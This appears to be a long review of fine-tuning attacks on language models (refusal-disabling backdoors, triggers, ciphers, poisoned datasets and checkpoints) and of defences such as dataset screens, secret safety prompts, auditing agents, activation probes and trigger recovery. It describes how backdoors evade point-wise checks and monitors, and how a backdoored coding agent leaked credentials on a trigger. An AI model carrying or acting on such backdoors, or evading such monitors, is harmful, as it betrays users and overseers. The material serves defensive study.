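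Their companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, supports this reading. In most of the backdoored models, the refusal direction was almost the same size as in a clean model. The backdoor against refusals also seemed unrelated to the model's own direction for not refusing, which may help explain why general directions failed to switch backdoors off in *Ghost Hunt*.

However, disabling refusals, even under a narrow condition, apparently requires changes that also affect how the model processes ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues tried training backdoors while penalising any change in that processing. Backdoors meant to disable refusals then mostly failed to form, with an average success rate of about 9% compared with about 39% without the penalty. Backdoors that made answers more negative in tone formed more easily.

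The evidence favours a bypass for trigger attacks on small open models, but it is weaker for ciphers. A model could recognise encoded harm and still comply, or its refusal mechanism might never respond to encoded text, as mismatched generalisation would predict. The CIFR probes can't distinguish between these explanations because they may only detect that a text is encoded.

Unlearning uses later training to try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors.

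### From open models to GPT

Researchers can only infer whether GPT models work the same way inside. Developers build open and closed models from similar components and train both to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they considered those models' safety training the closest available to that of leading closed models. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in all 13 models they tested, across five families. GPT-3.5 Turbo also responded to fine-tuning attacks much as Llama did. Because these findings are so widespread, it is a reasonable first guess that they apply to GPT-4.1.

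Details are much less likely to carry over to GPT models, because they already vary between open models. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor against refusals worked on 38% of triggered requests in a model with one billion parameters, 82% in one with eight billion and 40% in one with 70 billion. But a backdoor that made models label harmful requests as safe worked far less often in the eight-billion-parameter model (15%) than in the largest (96%). Vulnerability showed no consistent trend from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so these results can't be extrapolated to a GPT model of undisclosed size.

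Some of these backdoors were also cruder than the ones researchers have planted in GPT models. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, while the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo of 2023 rarely did. A better-hidden backdoor might work differently inside the model.

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are a closer comparison because the same company trained them, but they too differ from GPT-4.1. Only OpenAI can run the direct test, which is to fine-tune GPT-4.1 with a backdoor and check whether its internal signal of harm stays the same when the trigger appears.

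## How well detection and prevention work

Researchers have tested defences at each of the four points where a provider can intervene. The simplest checks, which judge one example or one prompt at a time, are the worst at catching conditional attacks.

### Screening datasets and fixed safety tests

A typical dataset screen gives each example a harm score and rejects the job if too many examples score above a threshold. This can catch openly harmful data, but it is much less effective against conditional behaviour, because a model also learns from how the examples relate to one another.

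Egler and colleagues recount a 2025 argument by Davies and colleagues that an attack can consist entirely of items that look harmless individually, and that no check of individual items can reliably detect such an attack. In cipher data, some examples teach the code and others use it. If some examples teach a model that 1 means flour, 2 means eggs and 3 means sugar, someone who reads only a list of numbers from another example can't tell that it is a cake recipe. A trigger is easier to notice, but the reviewer still has to compare examples. A German answer to a user named Ottilie looks unremarkable until the reviewer sees that everyone else gets English.

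Egler and colleagues ran the datasets for eight attacks through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset that mixed ordinary examples with a few adversarial ones, the tool flagged only ordinary examples. A stricter threshold would probably have hurt honest customers before it caught the attacker.

A fixed safety test has the same weakness, because its prompts would include the right trigger or encoding only by chance. These tests are still useful against cruder attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that routine audits can directly expose a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests altogether.

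### Adding refusals to the customer's data

During training, a provider can mix refusal examples into the customer's dataset. But a few may not be enough to offset the harmful examples, and a large number adds to the cost of every job.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, got more protection out of a few refusals by giving the provider a backdoor of its own. The provider generates a secret prompt $z$ from random tokens and puts it in front of the system prompt in each of its safety examples. With $N$ examples from the customer and $M-N$ from the provider, training minimises

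$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) \;+ \sum_{i=N+1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid z \,\|\, s_i, u_i)$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Once the model is in service, the provider silently adds $z$ to every conversation. The customer's examples never contain $z$, so the attacker's own data supplies the contrast that makes the provider's trigger work.

The researchers attacked two models with openly harmful examples and defended them with 11 refusals, one for each category of harm. They measured attack success by refusal matching and also had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

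| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Not attacked | 3.3% | 1.11 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 94.9% | 4.68 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary refusals | 34.9% | 2.49 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusals with secret prompt | 3.6% | 1.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not attacked | 5.5% | 1.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.6% | 4.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary refusals | 60.0% | 4.55 |
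| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Refusals with secret prompt | 14.9% | 1.73 |

Ordinary refusals did little to protect GPT-3.5 Turbo. The secret prompt helped far more, but attacks still succeeded almost three times as often as they did against the original model.

The protection came from the learned link between the secret prompt and refusing. Leaving the secret prompt out of Llama's conversations raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding it to a model trained on ordinary refusals hardly changed the rate. Readable secret prompts, with attack success rates of 7.3% and 7.6%, worked slightly less well than random ones and were easier for an attacker to guess.

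The method also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with data for a real task. For a Llama model learning to summarise dialogues, the attack success rate was 72.0% without a defence, 22.6% with ordinary refusals and 10.6% with the secret prompt. The quality score for the summaries fell only from 0.48 to 0.46.

A later test was less favourable. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) did their own safety training on a base version of Llama-2-7B, then compared the two defences on several datasets. After fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data, the model's harmfulness rate was 32.3% without a defence, 21.7% with added refusals and 3.7% with a secret trigger, close to the 3.3% it had started with. After fine-tuning on openly harmful data, the rates were 64.0%, 44.3% and 27.3%. The secret trigger therefore worked better against accidental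 harm by honest customers than against deliberate attacks. The results may differ from the earlier study's partly because this safety training was probably weaker than Meta's.

Hsiung and colleagues also found that refusals lasted longer when the original safety data differed from the customer's data. The choice of safety data changed the harmfulness rate by up to 10.3 percentage points. The researchers recommend that providers keep this data confidential, because an attacker who knew what it contained could pick training examples that resemble it.

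Neither study's main experiments included a trigger or cipher attack. To resist a cipher attack, the model would have to apply refusals it learned in plain English to encoded requests, and mismatched generalisation gives reason to doubt that it would. In a trigger attack, the attacker's trigger and the provider's secret would appear in the same conversation with opposite effects, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

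### Removing unknown backdoors and hardening models

Other defences change the training to weaken any backdoor the data may contain. One is the constrained objective that protects a model's opening tokens. Kim and Lee (2026) proposed another in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. The defender adds training examples in which four invented triggers produce strings of random words, so the model learns the attacker's backdoor and the defender's together. The defender then uses 128 clean examples to train the model to answer normally when the invented triggers appear. If the model has stored all the backdoors in a similar way, this should weaken the attacker's too.

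The defence worked in Kim and Lee's experiments. The attacker's backdoors, which made the models rude, worked on 83.5% to 96.3% of prompts in Llama-2-7B and 48.6% to 87.6% in Qwen3-8B, depending on the type of trigger. After the defence, no rate was above 0.9%. Training on the clean examples alone left three of the four Llama backdoors at 80% or higher. The defence did much better than that of Huang and colleagues, whose second backdoor erased only about 56% of the original backdoors. This may be because Huang and colleagues added the second backdoor after the first had formed, whereas Kim and Lee trained both at once.

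The defence made models worse at following instructions. A clean Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of test instructions properly, compared with 78% to 85% for the backdoored versions and 77% to 81% for the repaired ones. A provider would have to impose this loss on every customer, since it doesn't know which datasets contain a backdoor. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well on a backdoor that removes refusals, which is a broader change than a rude tone.

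Developers have proposed many ways to harden models in advance so that their refusals survive fine-tuning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. For every model, hardened or not, at least one attack raised the average StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

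These attackers had full access to the weights, so an API customer could do less than the result suggests. The result also shows that a defence's reputation can depend heavily on who attacks it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on hardening often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while independent testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

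### An agent that investigates each job

A human investigator who found odd text in a dataset would probably work out what it meant and then try it on the model. Egler and colleagues built an agent that does this automatically before the provider releases the model. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, without any special training. The agent can use six tools, in any order and as often as it likes:

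- read individual examples from the dataset
- have another model summarise the whole dataset in chunks
- send the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models
- run HEx-PHI with plain prompts
- run HEx-PHI with a chosen system prompt, trigger or encoding
- write and run Python code, for example to encode a question or decode an answer

At the end, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with an explanation. The provider chooses the score at which a job counts as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags.

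The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks, five of them on GPT-4.1, two on GPT-4o and one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two were the cipher attacks described earlier, and two trained the model to comply when given a particular system prompt. Another hid a small amount of adversarial data in a large ordinary dataset. Two used insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond programming, and one of these made the misbehaviour depend on a trigger. The last used subliminal learning, training the model on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model.

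Two of the five harmless fine-tunes, one on a dataset in Kashmiri and one on insecure code written for teaching, were deliberately awkward cases. The other three used Alpaca, HelpSteer (a general instruction dataset), and a set of questions about proteins and disease. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless fine-tunes per set.

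The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at three false positive rates. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack audit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model queries only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
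| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, queries, plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, queries, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, queries, tailored benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same with Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

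The best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 56.2%, or 90 of the 160 attack audits. The dataset was the most useful single source of evidence because the agent could use it to decide what to try on the model. Without it, the agent had to guess, and questioning the models alone was barely better than chance.

With the last set of tools, the agent detected each attack at least some of the time. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the dataset contains almost nothing to find. When it sampled examples individually, it usually missed the small amount of hidden data, but it found the attack using summaries that covered the whole file.

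### Why more tools did not always help

Adding summaries to the tailored benchmark cut detection at a 1% false positive rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding Python raised it to 56.2%. Detection at a 5% false positive rate stayed almost the same, so the agent's ability to find attacks can't have changed that much. The difference comes mainly from the scores of the harmless audits. A 1% rate allows one false alarm in 100, so if two or three harmless jobs score very high, the provider has to raise the threshold and loses most of its detections.

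The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the sample is small. One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and these audits were not even fully independent because they covered only five harmless models.

Giving the agent more tools tended to raise the scores of harmless jobs, sometimes for good reason. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. The teaching examples of insecure code could give an attacker working exploits. Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning on Alpaca can weaken refusals. But the agent gave the protein dataset high scores because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

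The labels are a problem in these cases because the researchers called a job harmless when its dataset had an innocent purpose, but the agent scored what the model would do. A better agent will find more real weaknesses in models whose owners meant no harm, and the test counts each one as an error. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough agent could jailbreak a harmless model and then report it.

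In a multi-agent version of the audit, ten agents examine the same job, and another reads their reports, investigates further and gives the final score. Using only the dataset and model queries, this version detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Single audits vary a lot, and having another agent review ten of them seems to remove many of the unjustified high scores.

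Changing the agent's tools affected detection more than changing its underlying model. When given the dataset and allowed to query the fine-tuned model, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and one based on Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably be better at decoding ciphers and planning an investigation. The researchers tried and failed to distract the agent with misleading data, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

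### What a flag is worth

Even a false positive rate of 1% is high for a provider with many customers. Suppose 1 job in 1,000 is malicious, so that 100,000 jobs include 100 attacks. At the agent's best rates, it flags about 56 of the attacks and 999 harmless jobs. The share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.562}{0.001 \times 0.562 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5%. A provider that rejected every flagged job would turn away roughly 18 honest customers for each attacker, and would still miss 44 attacks.

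Even if the agent caught every attack, only 9% of flagged jobs would be malicious at the same false positive rate. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while detection stayed at 56.2% would raise the share to 36%. Assuming that 1 job in 100 is malicious would also give 36% at the original rates.

Testing such a low false positive rate takes far more harmless models than researchers have used so far. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.1%, they would have to run it on about 3,000 independent harmless jobs and get no false alarms, by the $3/n$ rule for zero observed errors.

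A provider could instead review flagged jobs a second time. If the second review confirmed 90% of the malicious jobs it received and 5% of the harmless ones, about 51 malicious and 50 harmless jobs would remain flagged. Half of the final flags would then be correct, and overall detection would fall only from 56% to 51%. This works if the second review makes different mistakes from the first. If the first agent flagged a harmless job because fine-tuning really had weakened the model's refusals, another agent with the same instructions will probably flag it too. If the second review confirmed half of the harmless jobs instead of 5%, only 9% of the final flags would be correct.

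The second review should therefore use other evidence, such as a person's reading of the transcript or an explanation from the customer. It could also lead to a milder response. If the customer weakened the model's refusals by accident, the model needs more safety training, but the customer doesn't need to lose access to the service.

Two stages would also save money. Egler and colleagues put the cost of an audit that uses the dataset and model queries at about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. Running ten audits and a final one on every job would cost over $1 million for 100,000 jobs. Running them only on the 1,055 flagged jobs would cost roughly $12,000, plus at least $100,000 for the first round. But a second stage can't catch attacks that the first one missed. Lowering the first stage's threshold wouldn't help much, because the agent's detection rate rises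 only to 60.1% when it allows five times as many false alarms.

### Whether internal access helps

Egler and colleagues expected their agent to improve if it had access to the model's internals, which a provider can easily give it. Tests from 2026 had mixed results.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. Its method runs a set of unlabelled prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the activations, using a sparse autoencoder to separate changes in meaning from changes in style. The method distinguished contaminated from harmless fine-tunes with an AUROC of 1.000 in four model architectures and raised no false alarms. It worked at a contamination level well below the one at which harm began to appear in the models' answers, where any test of outputs would have failed. If this result holds up on larger and more varied collections of customer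 jobs, the method would address the auditing agent's false alarms.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports less encouraging results from giving such tools to an agent. Its benchmark has 56 models with hidden behaviours, many trained not to disclose them. Tools that performed well alone often failed to improve the agent's results. Tools that examine the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read answers, especially those that use other models to generate varied prompts. Models trained on demonstrations of a behaviour, as in most fine-tuning attacks, were harder to audit than those trained on documents describing it.

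*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also found no advantage from internal access, on the narrower problem of finding the task on which someone has poisoned a model, such as summarising or answering questions. Its method ranks candidate tasks by how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-token probabilities, then searches the answers on the top few for content that recurs in the tuned model but not in the original. Comparing activations did not improve the ranking.

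These findings are compatible. CANARY tests only whether a fine-tune is contaminated, and a broad internal shift may be enough to show that. An auditor that has to explain what the model will do, or on which task, still needs to observe the behavior.

### Training a model to name its trigger

A provider that knew the trigger could remove the backdoor or block prompts containing the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to get the model to reveal its trigger. Asking directly doesn't work, because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behaviour usually can't reason backwards from the behaviour to the trigger.

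The researchers first trained the poisoned model on its own data with questions and answers swapped, which made almost no difference alone. They then used reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger $t$, the researchers add it to ten test requests, and the reward depends on how often the unwanted behaviour appears:

$$R(t) = \frac{R_{\text{effect}}(t) + R_{\text{effect}}(t)\,R_{\text{length}}(t)}{2}$$

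$R_{\text{effect}}$ is the share of requests on which the candidate works, and $R_{\text{length}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for shorter candidates. For the model that speaks German to Ottilie, "Lisbon" would score 0 because no answers would be in German. "Ottilie" might work on nine of ten questions and, with a length score of 1, score 0.9. A long phrase that included her name might work equally often but score lower. The program also stores promising guesses and reuses them in training because early successes are too rare to teach the model much.

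The team tested five kinds of backdoor in models with seven and eight billion parameters. They scored each guess at the trigger by its overlap with the true one, from 0 to 1. Before reinforcement learning, no model averaged above 0.01. Afterwards, the averages ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training. The lowest score understates that model's success, because it had found a shortened version of the trigger that also worked.

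After the models were retrained to behave normally when the recovered triggers appeared, the backdoors' success rates fell from 54–100% to at most 5.1%. The same retraining with triggers from a standard search method left four of the five rates at 49–100%. The main side effect was excessive caution, and one model's XSTest score fell by 16 points.

The method has important limits as a check on customers' models. The defender has to know what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it, and training costs much more than a conventional test. All the models in the main experiments had backdoors, so the results don't show how often the method would produce a convincing "trigger" that nobody planted in a clean model. This could be common, because in the model with a coding backdoor, the method found many ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code, and Hughes and colleagues found that many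 unrelated words can break a model's refusals. The approach also doesn't transfer directly to ciphers, because an encoding rewrites the whole request rather than adding a phrase to it.

### Monitoring the model in use

If an attack gets past every earlier check, the provider can still catch it when the attacker starts sending harmful requests. Those requests have to use the trigger or cipher, so monitoring them gives the provider evidence that a fixed safety test lacks.

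*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compares three such monitors on CIFR. The first is a separate trusted model, a 2024 version of Claude that the customer could not have altered. The second is the fine-tuned model itself, which the provider asks to judge its own input. The third is a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. The provider trains a single probe on several harmless and cipher fine-tunes and applies it to all customers' models.

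The table shows each monitor's true positive rate (the share of encoded harmful requests it caught) and the range of its false positive rates across seven harmless test sets.

| Test | Trusted model | Model judging itself | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Scrambled alphabets, two in probe's training | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 100% |
| Scrambled alphabet, new to probe | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
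| Verse, in probe's training | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Verse, new to probe | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Letter grid, new to probe | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| False positives on harmless sets | 0.3–17.0% | 0.1–14.0% | 0–0.4% |

The probe's accuracy averaged 99.4% across the seven ciphers, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 99%. It scored 100% on each of the four ciphers in its training data and averaged 98.5% on the three new ones. The 98.5% figure is still strong, and it better indicates how the probe would handle an attacker's new cipher. The rates for all three monitors may reflect the encoding of the text as much as its harmfulness.

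Both prompted monitors had instructions to reject encoded messages, which makes scrambled letters look suspicious. The trusted model did much worse on verse, which looks like ordinary English. The tuned model had the advantage of having learned the cipher. But an attacker controls its training and could train it to label harmful requests as safe, so its good scores here may not hold against a determined attacker.

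The false positive rates are uncertain because they are derived from the paper's accuracy figures by assuming that every error on a harmless fine-tune was a false alarm. Under that assumption, OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged about 30% of questions about proteins, which seems too high for such dry material. The same tool caught only 0.2% of requests in one verse cipher and none in the other six ciphers. CIFR also tests the harmlessly fine-tuned models on plain harmful requests, so some of the errors may be harmful requests that the tool missed.

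Monitors classify each message separately, so at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a business that sends 10,000 messages a day would set off about 40 false alarms daily. A provider could wait for repeated flags before acting, because an attacker usually wants more than one answer and a probe that catches 97% of harmful requests is unlikely to miss many in a row. The probe adds very little computation, since it reuses activations that the model already computes.

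A monitor can detect triggers by testing whether a message switches off the model's refusals. BEAT, the method in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), attaches the user's message to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model stops refusing, the message probably contains a trigger. Shen and colleagues compared BEAT with a filter that looks for the triggers their own method had recovered. At a false positive rate of 5%, BEAT caught 100% and 90% of triggered prompts for two of the five backdoors but less than 2% for the other three. The filter caught between 80% and 100% for all five, but it requires compute-intensive training to find the trigger first.

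The CIFR paper didn't test its probe against adaptive attackers, who know about a defence and design their attack around it. Against such attackers, BEAT's AUROC stayed at 99.7% in one test but fell to 42%, worse than guessing, when the attacker knew the exact request BEAT used. BEAT's developers consider that scenario unrealistic because a provider can keep the request secret and change it at random.

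## What is known from deployed services

Outside researchers can attack a fine-tuning service and report the result, but they can't see how its checks work or what other customers have tried. Most public information about these services therefore comes from the companies that run them.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft say they check

OpenAI tests fine-tuned models for 13 categories of harm, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. It blocks a model that fails in any category and tells the customer which ones it failed. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says the company also continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them, but gives no details of either.

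OpenAI also appears to screen training data, although its account of its safety checks doesn't mention this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that the service rejected their training files as unsafe without explanation. The complaints don't show how the screening works or how often it is wrong.

Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud, describes two checks. The first scans the dataset for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. The second simulates a conversation with the trained model and blocks the model if it produces harmful content too often. Customers can't change the thresholds for either check. Microsoft's list of harmful content has no separate category for illegal instructions, although OpenAI's does. This documentation dates from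 when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the newest models customers could tune on the service, so the current checks may differ.

Egler and colleagues classify dataset filters, tests of the tuned model and moderation during use as "point-wise" detection, which checks items one at a time. In experiments, this kind of detection performed poorly against conditional attacks. Neither company says it tests models with the triggers or encodings suggested by their training data. The companies may do so without announcing it, since a detailed public description would also help attackers.

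The checks also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer reports retraining GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings and random seed on a dataset that had previously passed OpenAI's tests, but this time the model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. When researchers report that a tuned model passed a provider's checks, the result applies only to the checks in use at the time.

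### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

In May 2026, OpenAI began closing the fine-tuning service that researchers had used for most of the GPT experiments. Later model retirements will also remove the models customers have already fine-tuned. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and an earlier version of it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
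| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano shut down, along with their tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI had promised that tuned models would keep running until it retired the models they were based on, so in May their end date was still open. On 14 October, OpenAI announced the January shutdown, which means a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the result for about a week. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but customers have to ask its sales team.

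OpenAI gave practical reasons for ending fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers in which the company said that its newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting them is cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that fewer uses now require fine-tuning. For the October retirements, OpenAI cited reliability and a simpler choice of models.

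OpenAI gave no reason for the January retirements. It gave three months' notice, while its policy sets six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI didn't say whether that exception applied. Its public explanations don't mention fine-tuning attacks, and there is no good evidence that such attacks influenced the decision.

Sawers notes that despite the closure, businesses can still tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's. Microsoft is also keeping some GPT models available for tuning longer than OpenAI is.

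### Repeating the GPT experiments

The October shutdown went ahead, as *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported a few days later. Researchers can therefore no longer use OpenAI's standard API to repeat the 2023 backdoor experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cipher attack on GPT-4 or the poisoning experiments that counted German answers. They also can't regrade the saved answers from 2023 the same way, because GPT-4 was the judge.

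Researchers can still reanalyse published data and run the same kind of attack on another model. If the attack works there too, that is evidence the weakness is general. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new model might have better safety training, the provider might train it differently, or a check might have removed some of the data. Running the old and new models side by side could help separate these explanations, but only OpenAI can now do that.

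There is no obvious way to answer some questions, such as why GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the comparisons that might explain the difference.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed the three GPT-4.1 models as available for ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4o for fine-tuning with images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers rather than showing it examples of them. OpenAI has since shut down GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Existing customers who still qualify have until 6 January to repeat experiments on GPT-4.1, such as the cipher attacks that Egler and colleagues studied.

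After that, Microsoft's service will be the main option. Microsoft says that training on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will end no earlier than 14 April 2027, and that tuned versions will run until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers GPT-4o training until at least the end of September 2026 and use of their tuned models until 31 March 2027. Repeating an experiment on Microsoft's service would not replicate it exactly, because Microsoft runs its own checks.

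Newer GPT models are harder to study. In May 2026, Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but only for approved customers. The published cipher and trigger attacks fine-tuned GPT models on example answers, so they don't show how well a similar attack would work when the customer supplies a reward instead.

### Open weights and gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models will remain available whatever happens to its API, so they are useful for reproducible research. But they lack the protections that a fine-tuning service can offer, because no provider sees the training data or how the models are used.

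OpenAI tried to estimate the danger before it released these models in August 2025. Its researchers simulated a well-resourced attacker by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing the weights.

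The study assumed that the attacker was also the user, and examined how much harm that person could do. A backdoor, by contrast, harms users who believe the model is safe. Even a model too weak to help with a biological weapon can do serious damage if it has access to a company's files.

### Warnings about shared models and datasets

Many people download open models that somebody else has altered. One popular kind is the "abliterated" model, which has had the direction that controls refusal removed, much as Arditi and colleagues did. Abliterated versions of most popular open models, including gpt-oss, are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In October 2026, Schneier's *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* drew attention to a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that any edited model could also contain a backdoor.

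ProjectDiscovery built two backdoored models to test the danger, the first with 1.5 billion parameters and the second with seven billion. It connected the larger one to Codex CLI, an OpenAI programming tool that can work with a user's files. The model answered ordinary requests normally but leaked the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Backdoors can therefore do more than produce harmful text, since a model that operates tools can act on a trigger without its user reading or approving an answer.

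A month later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft's security teams gave a similar warning in *Trained to betray*. They discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A developer who builds a model from public datasets and checkpoints could therefore inherit a backdoor from either or both.

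Schneier compares the problem to supply-chain attacks on ordinary software, and some of the same precautions help. A user can compare a file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one its publisher lists. This detects tampering after publication but doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. The user can also compare the fine-tuned weights with the originals, but every fine-tune changes the weights, so a difference doesn't show that anything is wrong. Starting from the original developer's release and fine-tuning it in-house avoids relying on an untrusted publisher, though a poisoned dataset could still introduce a backdoor.

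### Misuse outside research

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of anyone using a cipher or trigger fine-tuning attack to cause real harm. ProjectDiscovery's model was a demonstration, as were the attacks on GPT models. Open models with their refusals removed are common, but their makers advertise the change, so they aren't evidence of hidden backdoors.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful attack is hard to notice. A provider that can't read a cipher won't find harmful requests written in it when checking its logs, and a company with a backdoored model may never see the trigger. A provider that does catch an attacker has no general duty to tell the public, and doing so could reveal how its detection works. With open models, there may be nobody in a position to notice an attack.

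Suppose that ten attacks have taken place and that each had a 5% chance of both being discovered and becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them is

$$(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Someone who had thought it equally likely that there had been ten attacks or none should then lower the probability of ten attacks only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.37$$

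If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the same lack of public reports would lower the probability to about 0.1%. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. It probably differs between hosted services and downloaded models.

A better reason to expect few attacks on GPT models through fine-tuning services is that criminals have easier options. Someone who wants harmful answers can download an abliterated model for free, without giving a provider payment details or training data. Attacking a hosted model is worth the trouble only if it is much more capable than the open ones, and GPT-4.1 no longer is. This argument doesn't apply to backdoors in shared models, where the attacker wants to reach other people's computers.

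### Disclosing and publishing attacks

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually report it privately to the company responsible and give it time to release a fix before they publish. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their fine-tuning results before publishing them in 2023. They accepted that OpenAI might change its service in response, which could prevent other researchers from reproducing the attack.

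This practice suits fine-tuning attacks less well than ordinary software flaws. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but these attacks exploit how models learn, so a provider can usually only make them harder. This makes it unclear when a company has fixed the problem and how long researchers should wait. A provider can add a check to a hosted service for all its customers at once. With an open model, the developer can release a better version but can't change the copies people already have. Similarly, a site that takes down a backdoored model can't remove it from users' machines.

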